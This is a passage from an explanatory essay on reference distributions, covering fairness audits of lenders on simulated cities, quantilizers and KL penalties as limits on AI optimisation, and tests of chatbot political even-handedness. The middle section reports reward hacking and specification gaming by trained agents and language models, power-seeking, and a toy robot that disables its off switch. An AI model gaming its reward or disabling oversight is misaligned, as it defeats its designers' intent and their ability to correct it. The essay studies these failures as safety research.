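Nobody knows for certain whether a real lender is fair, so Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on artificial cities. Each had 800 residents, about 35% of whom belonged to a protected group concentrated in some areas. In most of the tests, bad outcomes also clustered for harmless reasons unrelated to where that group lived. In the unfair cities, living in an area with a larger share of protected residents made a bad outcome more likely. Someone with a 50% chance of a bad outcome where that share was 15% would have had about a 62% chance where it was 55%.

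The first audits used the true protected shares and merit. When the simulated fair system left out geographic clustering, the audit flagged 15.9% of fair cities. When it used the true fair probabilities, which no real auditor would know, the audit flagged 5.3%. The first rate is higher because harmless clusters sometimes overlap by chance with the areas where the protected group lives, and a model without clustering counts that overlap as discrimination.

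Adding the surface reduces these false alarms, but a flexible surface also hides real bias.

| Grid | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged if every grid had 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 × 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| 6 × 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% | 24.6% |

The 2 × 2 grid is too coarse to represent the harmless clusters, so the audit misclassifies some of them as bias. The finest grids can represent the protected group's neighbourhoods, so a surface fitted on one of them to a biased system's decisions absorbs much of the bias, and the simulated "fair" decisions reproduce it.

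A weakness of this approach is that r separates variation by scale rather than cause. Legitimate risks can be local, such as flooding along one street, while discrimination can cover half a city. If the protected group lived mostly in the north, even a 2 × 2 grid could absorb a bias against northerners. Barakov and colleagues adjusted mainly for named factors such as expected claims, which are easier to challenge than a smooth surface. But an auditor who uses only named factors will miss legitimate causes that nobody has recorded.

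### Why a threshold from another city fails

A regulator might prefer to publish one threshold for everyone. To test this approach, Jafta and colleagues found the score that 5% of fair cities exceeded when there was no harmless clustering, then applied it to cities with some harmless clustering. They compared the results with those from local calibration, which simulates fair decisions for each city separately, here on a 3 × 3 grid.

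| | Borrowed threshold | Local calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities flagged, true protected shares and merit known | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair cities flagged, both estimated | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities flagged, both known | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Unfair cities flagged, both estimated | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold fails because harmless clustering makes fair cities differ more from one another. Clustering raised their average expected disparity only slightly, from 0.0424 to 0.0439. But differences between cities grew from 8% to 67% of the variance in measured disparity, so many more fair cities had high scores.

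Using the borrowed threshold of 0.0441, an audit would wrongly flag one simulated city as unfair and miss another that is unfair. The researchers chose these two cities to illustrate the problem. The fair city scored 0.0468, but 31% of fair outcomes for that city would have scored as high. The unfair city scored 0.0405, which is below the borrowed threshold but above the city's own threshold of 0.0396.

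The same group had already used B-FAIR on real car insurance prices in Chicago, with a threshold based on randomly shuffled data. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an initial disparity of 0.0037, just below the threshold of 0.00372. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty about the protected shares, the average disparity rose to 0.0040 and all 500 versions exceeded the threshold, so they put the probability of a disparity above it at 1.00. They estimated a premium gap of 11% to 12%.

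That certainty isn't justified. Shuffling normally breaks up harmless clusters along with the rest, the mistake the later protocol is designed to avoid. The threshold also seems to have been calibrated for a single best estimate rather than for the versions compared with it. The gap may well be real, since the news organisation ProPublica had found a similar one in the same data by another method.

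### What it means to pass

A realistic audit, using estimates of protected shares and merit, missed 77.6% of the unfair cities and passed 96.6% of the fair ones, so a pass is weak evidence that a city is fair. A flag is much more informative. If half of all systems were unfair in the way the simulations assume, about 45% of those that passed would be unfair, compared with about 87% of those flagged. If only one system in ten were unfair, a pass would lower the chance of unfairness from 10% to about 8%, and a flag would raise it to 42%.

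These figures apply to cities of 800 people with one strength of bias. A weaker bias would presumably be even easier to miss. Jafta and colleagues say that passing is weak evidence of fairness, and a company that advertised a pass as proof would be misleading its customers.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats flagging unfairness and certifying fairness as separate tasks, each with its own error guarantees. To certify a system, an auditor should assume that its bias exceeds some tolerable level and require strong evidence otherwise. Jafta and colleagues' protocol starts by assuming fairness, so a lack of evidence helps the company.

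Better data on neighbourhoods might help detect more unfair cities. Local calibration caught 43.8% of them with the true protected shares and merit, but 22.4% with estimates based on 800 individual records. Most of this gap arises because the estimates make the areas look more alike than they are. Census figures, which Barakov and colleagues used, might close part of it.

### Whether more data can decide what is legitimate

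Jafta and colleagues argue that more data can't determine which geographic variation is legitimate. They are right that this requires a value judgement, but they overstate how intractable the statistical problem is.

Statisticians call this problem spatial confounding. *Spatial Confounding* (Pim, Prates and Carvalho, 2026) explains that a flexible surface can account for the same pattern as any factor that varies smoothly across the map, so a model may attribute the pattern to either. *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias and Precision* (2010) shows that when a factor and a hidden cause vary at the same scale, adding a spatial term to the model may not correct the bias at all.

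But *Identifiability of Treatment Effects with Unobserved Spatially Varying Confounders* (2026) proves that many common models can separate the two under fairly mild conditions. *The Spatial Confounding Endgame* (Huang, 2026) gives three requirements: the data must keep revealing finer detail, the factor must vary enough at small scales compared with the hidden cause, and the confounding must fade at those scales. These results suggest that enough closely spaced data could in principle distinguish bias from chance overlap in the simulated cities, where the harmless clusters are unrelated to the protected group's geography and about as smooth. In a real city nobody could be sure, because spatial data can't test the third requirement, as Huang also proves.

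A new kind of data can help more than extra records of the same kind. In Luton, claims data explained most of the gap, which more premium records alone could not have done. Reynolds, writing for the regulator in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, says the regulator will probably never be able to explain the rest. Even a complete explanation would not settle whether careful drivers should pay more because their neighbours' cars get stolen.

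When the declaration is poor, more data can also raise the false-alarm rate. With a 3 × 3 grid and the true protected shares and merit, the audit flagged 5.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 6.8% with 800 and 10.2% with 1,600. The surface only approximates the harmless clusters, and a larger audit is more likely to detect the difference. A bank with 100,000 applicants could face a much higher false-alarm rate. Jafta and colleagues recommend stating the declaration as a distance and reporting the verdicts for coarser and finer grids too. This would show a regulator how much the verdict depends on the grid, but it wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

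### Declaring the yardstick first

Jafta and colleagues require the regulator to record both declarations before anyone examines the outcomes, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. In the table of grids, a 5 × 5 grid flagged 14.6% of unfair cities and a 3 × 3 grid flagged 46.6%, so a company that could choose after seeing the results would prefer the 5 × 5 grid. A campaigner could choose a 2 × 2 grid, which flags more of the fair systems as unfair.

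Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two versions of this abuse. An analyst can keep one measure and vary which groups to test, or keep the groups and search for a measure that gives the desired answer. Meding and Hagendorff think the usual remedies for selective reporting, including preregistration, work for the first version, but that remedies for the second are still at an early stage. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues for preregistering experiments on AI agents, because researchers can try different models, prompts and settings until they get the result they want.

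The rule is good, but a lender could still run private trials on its own decisions first, so the regulator should choose the grid itself instead of letting the lender pick from a menu. A test declared early can also be a bad test. Utah's partisan bias test would have been just as misleading if the legislature had adopted it years before drawing a map.

Before seeing how the grids performed, the researchers decided to choose r by taking the coarsest grid that had an acceptable false-alarm rate and detected nearly as much unfairness as the most sensitive grid. No grid met both conditions, so they used 3 × 3, the coarsest with an acceptable false-alarm rate. They made this choice before seeing any locally calibrated results and disclosed it, which is reasonable in a simulation study. In a real audit, the declaration should also specify a fallback in case the planned rule gives no answer. Otherwise,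 the company and its critics will argue over what to do instead once they know whom each option favours.

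## Quantilizers and reference models: limiting an AI to ordinary behaviour

An auditor uses a reference distribution to check past decisions. The designer of an AI agent can use one in advance to limit what the agent does. The agent still tries to get a high score, but it has to stay close to a base distribution over actions, which the designer trusts to be mostly safe. The base distribution might describe how people usually do the task.

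### Why maximising a flawed score is dangerous

An AI system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same boost, because this earned more points than finishing the race. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives this and other examples of agents that score well without doing what the designer wanted.

A score that works well for ordinary actions can be badly wrong about extreme ones. Suppose a company rates 1,000 possible plans by forecast profit. The forecasts are roughly right for 999 of them, but one disastrous plan gets the highest rating because of a bug in the forecasting software. A random pick has a one-in-1,000 chance of landing on that plan, while a program that maximises forecast profit will choose it every time. Searching through more plans only makes the program more likely to find other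 bugs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target.

Knowing that the score might be wrong doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents in worlds where a few situations report false rewards. It proves that an agent with no way to learn which reports are false can do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the reported reward only as evidence about the true one.

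### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that optimises less hard. A quantilizer with parameter q, a number between 0 and 1, works as follows:

1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by expected score.
2. Keep the best ones, going down the list until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

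With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent approaches a maximiser that can choose any action the base distribution allows.

The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer never picks a discarded action, and it picks a kept one with probability p(a)/q, or less if the action straddles the cut-off. So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

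Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. To apply this to a disaster, let the cost be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. If an action drawn from the base distribution causes the disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous, or even what kind of disaster to expect.

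According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If a strategy gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, a cost that falls only on that action would break the bound. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore obey the same cap, and the highest-scoring one gives each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the best, until the total reaches 1.

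Choosing q is harder. If actions from the base distribution have an average error of c, and the designer will tolerate an average error of r, *Embedded Agency* recommends setting q to c/r. But c is hard to estimate, and a smaller q will always look better by the flawed score. In the company example, the chance of disaster is 1% at q = 0.1, 10% at q = 0.01 and 100% at q = 0.001. The forecast profit rises each time, so a manager who watches only the forecasts will keep lowering q.

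A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. Taking the best of 100 draws therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Similarly, a party that keeps its favourite of 100 neutral maps has about a 1% chance of getting a one-in-10,000 map.

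### When the guarantee says little

The bound covers only harm, so it can miss the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose half of ordinary actions have hidden benefits worth 100 and the other half have hidden harms worth 100. Ordinary behaviour then breaks even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and lose 100 each time. Its expected harm is twice that of the base distribution, which is within the bound, but it no longer gets the benefits that offset that harm.

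Carey worked out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. It does so if the score can leave out unlimited harm but only limited benefit. If the score can leave out unlimited benefit but only limited harm, either copying the base distribution or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If it can leave out unlimited amounts of both, only copying gives any guarantee.

Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and maximisers on three tasks, using recordings of people doing each one.

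| Task | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | Recordings | Quantilizers compared with imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Keep hopping forwards | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, without trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

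The maximisers gamed the score in all three tasks. They parked on the right-hand hill in one, leaned forward until they fell over in another, and trapped the ball between two bumpers in pinball. Quantilizers beat them every time, but plain imitation usually did about as well. The pinball result is the most discouraging, because only there did the theoretical guarantee apply. One likely reason is lack of data, since with q = 0.1, an agent that starts with 380 games has only 38 left to learn from.

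Everitt and colleagues get a stronger result, though under convenient assumptions. Suppose an agent can remain in any situation it likes, rewards run from 0 to 1, and 0.1% of situations report false rewards. Their quantilizing agent picks at random among the situations that report a reward of at least about 0.97. If at least about 3% of situations meet that threshold, the agent loses no more than about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible agent, whereas a maximiser can lose nearly everything.

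They also explain why sampling whole strategies can fail. If thousands of strategies all get their reward from the same faulty situation, choosing randomly among the best strategies will nearly always lead there. They therefore designed a more general agent whose options draw rewards from different situations, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use. As with electoral maps, the result depends on what counts as a separate alternative and how much weight each one gets.

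### Many choices in a row

The bound of 1/q applies to a single random draw. If an agent makes T choices and quantilizes each one separately, any sequence of actions can become 1/q times as likely at every step. Its probability is then at most

(base probability of the sequence) × q⁻ᵀ.

With q = 0.01, three choices are enough to remove all protection against a one-in-a-million sequence.

Suppose a six-digit code opens the floodgates of a dam, and the base distribution types digits at random, so it would enter the code one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the best-scoring tenth of the digits at each step, which is a single digit. If the flawed score is highest for the code's next digit at each step, the quantilizer will type the code every time, even though each keystroke is ordinary on its own. If it chose a whole six-digit code at once, with the same q, its chance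 of entering the right one would be at most one in 100,000.

Choosing whole plans restores the bound but leaves the agent very little freedom at each step. If a plan consists of 1,000 choices and can be at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, each choice can be only about 0.5% more likely on average. The agent can depart further from the base distribution on a few important choices if it stays closer on the rest, but it has to evaluate complete plans to know which choices are important.

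Quantilizing each choice separately is safe enough if each causes harm independently of the others, because total expected harm is then at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to long tasks, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the best strategy. The floodgate example violates the assumption because the harm comes entirely from the combination of digits.

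### Penalising distance from a reference model

Developers of chatbots have long used a looser version of the same idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, training usually also penalises the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, often the version from before this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

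r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined as

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)).

The sum runs over all possible answers. The logarithm measures how much more likely each answer has become, and the formula averages this over the answers the trained model gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

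A quantilizer caps how much more likely each action can become. KL limits only an average, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare answer costs little if the answer remains fairly uncommon. Suppose the reference model causes some disaster one time in a million and training raises this to 1%. If everything else stays in proportion, the divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

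The disaster has become 10,000 times as likely, but the logarithm turns this into 9.2, and the formula multiplies that by only 0.01.

A quantilizer's divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), because every action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely. We can therefore compare the two limits at the same divergence. The table gives the highest probability each limit allows for an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution.

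| Divergence | Limit on KL alone | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 nats | 1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

KL does usefully rule out any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, because giving that answer any probability makes the divergence infinite. Some other measures, such as total variation distance, would let an agent move 1% of its probability onto something that the reference model never does.

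### What researchers proved in 2024

Two papers from 2024 showed how a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is small. One traced the failure to errors in the reward, and the other to errors in the reference model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, divide the reward into the true value of an answer and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a model can get an enormous average reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, while its answers are no better than before.

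For example, suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that rewards this large are all error. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds roughly 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Rewards above a million add the same 10 points if they occur just once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is then only about 0.0003 nats. A quantilizer can't exploit errors in this way. By the bound, its average overestimate is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however heavy the tail.

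Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty can make answers as good as we like, provided that the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random sequences of text, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also used a search program to find text with unusually high rewards. The best text it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. So this failure probably did not affect those models. But errors in real reward models are unlikely to be independent of true value, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked.

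The reference model is also a problem, because it usually only imitates the people the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the original. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but a good imitator gives that action a probability of one in 1,000 because it is uncertain. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

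More data doesn't solve this. An ideal imitator would consider every possible explanation of the person's behaviour and give simpler ones more weight. But each explanation has a rival that agrees with it until some new kind of event happens, and from then on predicts actions that maximise the agent's reward. Data from before the event fits both equally well. If describing the rival takes Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to the rival's behaviour for as long as it likes, and its total divergence from the imitator will be only about Δ bits. If Δ is 100, that is 69 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million actions.

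Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent was built on Mixtral, which also wrote the student's replies and served as the reference model. With a total allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowance at the start, because after a few silences the reference model also predicted silence.

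With an allowance of 10 nats, the teacher went silent less reliably but still got worse. GPT-3.5 preferred the reference model's conversations to this teacher's in 84.7% of comparisons. Ten nats is enough to let a model always do something that the reference model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment doesn't confirm their whole theory, since silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it shows why developers should watch the total divergence as well as the average per token (a word or piece of a word).

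Their proposed solution is a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour gives it, and asks a human for help with whatever probability is left over. If any plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. With high probability, this makes a limit relative to the imitator at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Requests for help also become rare over time. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that meets many unfamiliar situations would ask for help quite often.

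### Reference models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the doubts about KL penalties. In one, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models to score well with an AI judge, then had a stronger judge grade the results. The models exploited the first judge's weaknesses in a similar way with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

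Some developers no longer use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training that succeeded without it, including a 2025 project that rewarded reasoning using fixed rules. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad reward without improving the reward. That seems right, although a hedge is worth having when the reward may contain errors that nobody has found.

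Other researchers try to keep the model where the reward is reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model barely affect its reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, and stopped models from tricking an AI judge of mathematics. Replacing the reference model with the current model from time to time also leads to flatter regions, which helps explain why these resets can be useful. But each reset allows the model to move further, so its total distance from the original has no fixed limit.

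The reference distribution can also describe the features of answers inside a reward model, rather than their probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features are far from those of the reference model's typical answers. This penalty could catch an answer with unusual features even if its wording is fairly ordinary.

None of these methods caps the probability of each action as a quantilizer does. For moderate values of q, one can draw many answers and choose from the best, but each choice takes about 100 draws at q = 0.01 and a million at q = 0.000001. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer would avoid drawing so many answers, but a researcher who worked on a related proposal says in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter that how to do this is an open problem.

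### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

Choosing at random isn't safe by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results on power-seeking to quantilizers whose base distribution treats all outcomes as equally likely. If most of the available outcomes require an agent to keep control of resources, most of the high-scoring ones usually will too. A quantilizer's safety therefore has to come from its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to find one that can be trusted.

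Records of human behaviour are the obvious source for a reference model, but they include ordinary human faults. Suppose that 1% of a sales team's messages mislead the customer, and that these messages sell the most. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that maximises sales could mislead every customer without breaking its bound. The bound protects against rare misconduct but does little to prevent common misconduct that increases the stated reward. Carey's *When to use quantilization* states the necessary assumption that this reward accounts for the mistakes the demonstrators often make.

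Deleting the misleading messages from the records first would help, but somebody would have to decide which messages are misleading, and using a base distribution was supposed to save us from having to list faults. The designer also has to decide whose behaviour to record. An ordinary answer to a medical question would be different for experienced nurses, the general public and the staff of one company.

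Even a faithful copy of human behaviour may be too dangerous if an AI system acts far more often than people do. If people cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a system that makes a billion decisions would cause about 1,000 such disasters just by copying people. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause 100,000.

The cap also applies to rare good actions. If one researcher in a million would think of a particular cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will propose it at most one time in 10,000, even if its score correctly ranks the cure first. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. Accepting this limit makes most sense when mistakes are irreversible and the score is unreliable. If we can easily check each proposal before anyone acts on it, there is less reason to exclude the unusual ones.

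A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to give the systems it creates the same restraint. MIRI replies that the quantilizer will probably avoid handing over to a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. That condition holds for a base distribution drawn from nurses or accountants, but the reply is less reassuring for one drawn from AI researchers, who train systems to maximise scores as part of their normal work.

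### Sampling goals instead of actions

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not need a record of safe behaviour. It samples a set of goals and penalises the agent for actions that change how well it could achieve them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that goal down.

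Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect to collect for sampled goal i if it took action a in situation s and pursued that goal from then on. Let a₀ be a baseline action, such as doing nothing. A common version of the method gives the agent its ordinary reward minus

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where λ sets how cautious the agent should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which reduces the incentive to manipulate particular abilities.

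Suppose a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase. We sample three goals, and only the second requires the vase to be intact. With λ = 1, the robot's options might look like this.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable reward for the three goals | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, breaking the vase | 1 | 10, 0, 5 | 5 ÷ 20 | 0.75 |
| Long route | 0.9 | 10, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
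| Disable the off switch, then take the short route carefully | 1 | 15, 10, 10 | 15 ÷ 20 | 0.25 |

The robot takes the long route, although nobody gave it instructions about vases or off switches. Disabling the switch would help with all three goals, so that action gets the largest penalty.

Researchers first tested AUP in small grid worlds with one possible side effect per level. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. An agent earns points for tasks such as building patterns, but it can easily destroy existing ones, and the damage may spread long after it has left. *SafeLife 1.0* expected AUP to need more research before it could work in large, changing worlds.

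*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that AUP worked in SafeLife with just one sampled goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused, with only a modest loss of efficiency. This is impressive because the researchers didn't pick the goal for its relevance to the damage. But SafeLife is a computer game, so the result is only limited evidence about what would happen in a hospital or a bank.

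The method depends on how the goals are sampled. In the grid worlds, researchers could assign random rewards to everything the agent might observe. In SafeLife, an agent would need an impractical amount of experience to learn how well it could pursue such a goal. The researchers therefore let an agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number, and used that number as the goal's reward. The goal therefore reflects whatever the network learned to represent during random exploration.

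Goals drawn this way can miss things people care about. If none of the three goals in the example had needed the vase, breaking it would have carried no penalty, and the robot would have taken the short route. Adding more goals makes this less likely only if the procedure that generates them can produce goals involving vases. A random goal is also as likely to concern the position of a speck of dust as someone's medical records, unless the designer gives the records more weight.

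Designers also have to choose the strength of the penalty, λ. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has little effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to adjust λ automatically as the agent works, so that the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes stays below a target. This removes some guesswork, but people still have to decide which outcomes are undesirable and notice when they occur. The method also allows other scoring functions in place of the sampled goals.

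## Chatbots: comparing answers with mirrored prompts, people and other models

People ask chatbots about abortion, immigration and whom to vote for, and these questions have no agreed correct answers. Researchers therefore often judge a chatbot's answer by comparing it with the same chatbot's answer to a mirrored prompt, with answers from a group of people, or with answers from other AI models.

### Asking for both sides

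In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness, along with results for its own chatbot, Claude, and four competitors. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt tells the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other tells it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. An AI grader reads both answers and gives three scores:

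- Even-handedness: whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven.
- Opposing perspectives: whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the model does what the prompt requests or avoids it.

Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude scored slightly below two competitors even though Anthropic, which ran the test, had steered it towards even-handedness by rewriting its standing instructions to discourage unsolicited political opinions and encourage neutral terms.

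Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer merely remarked that the issue is complex and people disagree, or in which one side got a much more persuasive essay. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. I side with Claude's stricter reading, but nothing in the data proves it right. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has "no agreed-upon definition".

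### How language and wording change the results

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) reported a similar paired test, published in November, of 11 models in 16 languages and on 14 topics. Their grader rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. Balance was lowest on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were balanced, and all 11 models were uneven in the same direction. When three judges from different developers graded the same pairs, the share they rated balanced ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. This 11.3-point gap between judges is larger than the eight-point gap between the top four models in Anthropic's results.

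Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where a model's supposedly neutral writing falls between the two sides, which the paired test misses. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A simple classifier learned to tell the model's arguments for the position from its arguments against, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. The researchers call the average position of these passages the neutral point. Nobody has to define the political centre, because the model's own arguments set both ends of the scale.

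Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, the topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or reversed on another, so a developer can't correct for this with one adjustment per language. The pattern was similar in every model, but all the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the differences between languages may come from the translations.

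Systematic variation was also the smaller part of the total. The other 88% came from differences among prompts in the same language on the same topic, and it remained when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers. If we average over n differently worded prompts for one combination of model, language and topic, systematic differences make up roughly

12 ÷ (12 + 88 ÷ n)

of the variation in the averages. This comes to 12% for one prompt, 58% for the ten that the researchers used and 90% for 66. Pooling results across models or languages reduces the noise further, as the researchers did for their main findings. But a screenshot of one biased answer is very weak evidence about a model's general behaviour.

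The neutral point is an imperfect measure. Its correlation with human raters on individual passages was between 0.31 and 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the humans. The correlation was higher for averages over whole topics, at 0.51 to 0.77.

### Training a model on slanted articles

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) tested how far training could change an even-handedness score. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on political articles that Claude had written from progressive or conservative viewpoints. They labelled each prompt with the article's slant in one version, shuffled the labels in a second, and left them out in a third. They then tested the models on 1,350 of Anthropic's prompt pairs.

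| Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained on slanted articles without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels, then told to be unbiased | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The correct labels helped the model separate the slant from the task, but recovered less than half of the lost even-handedness. The one-sided training articles came from both political camps, but mixing them did not produce a balanced model. Harris and colleagues treat the exact figures with caution because the grader was closely related to the model that wrote the articles.

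The original model was the most even-handed of the four and also refused most often. These results may be connected, because the rubric that Amayuelas and colleagues used counts a pair as balanced if the model declines both requests. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score by refusing to discuss politics, so developers should publish the refusal rate with any even-handedness score.

### When one mirror is not enough

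A paired prompt compares an answer with a single counterpart. If one essay runs to 500 words and its mirror image to 400, the pair alone doesn't show whether a gap of 100 words is unusual. The model's essays for the same side might vary from 300 to 700 words depending on how the user phrases the request. An auditor could find out by rewording each side's prompt many times and comparing the gap between the sides with the ordinary gaps within a side, which would serve as a small reference distribution. This would still show only whether the two sides get the same treatment, so a model that writes equally bad essays for both would pass.

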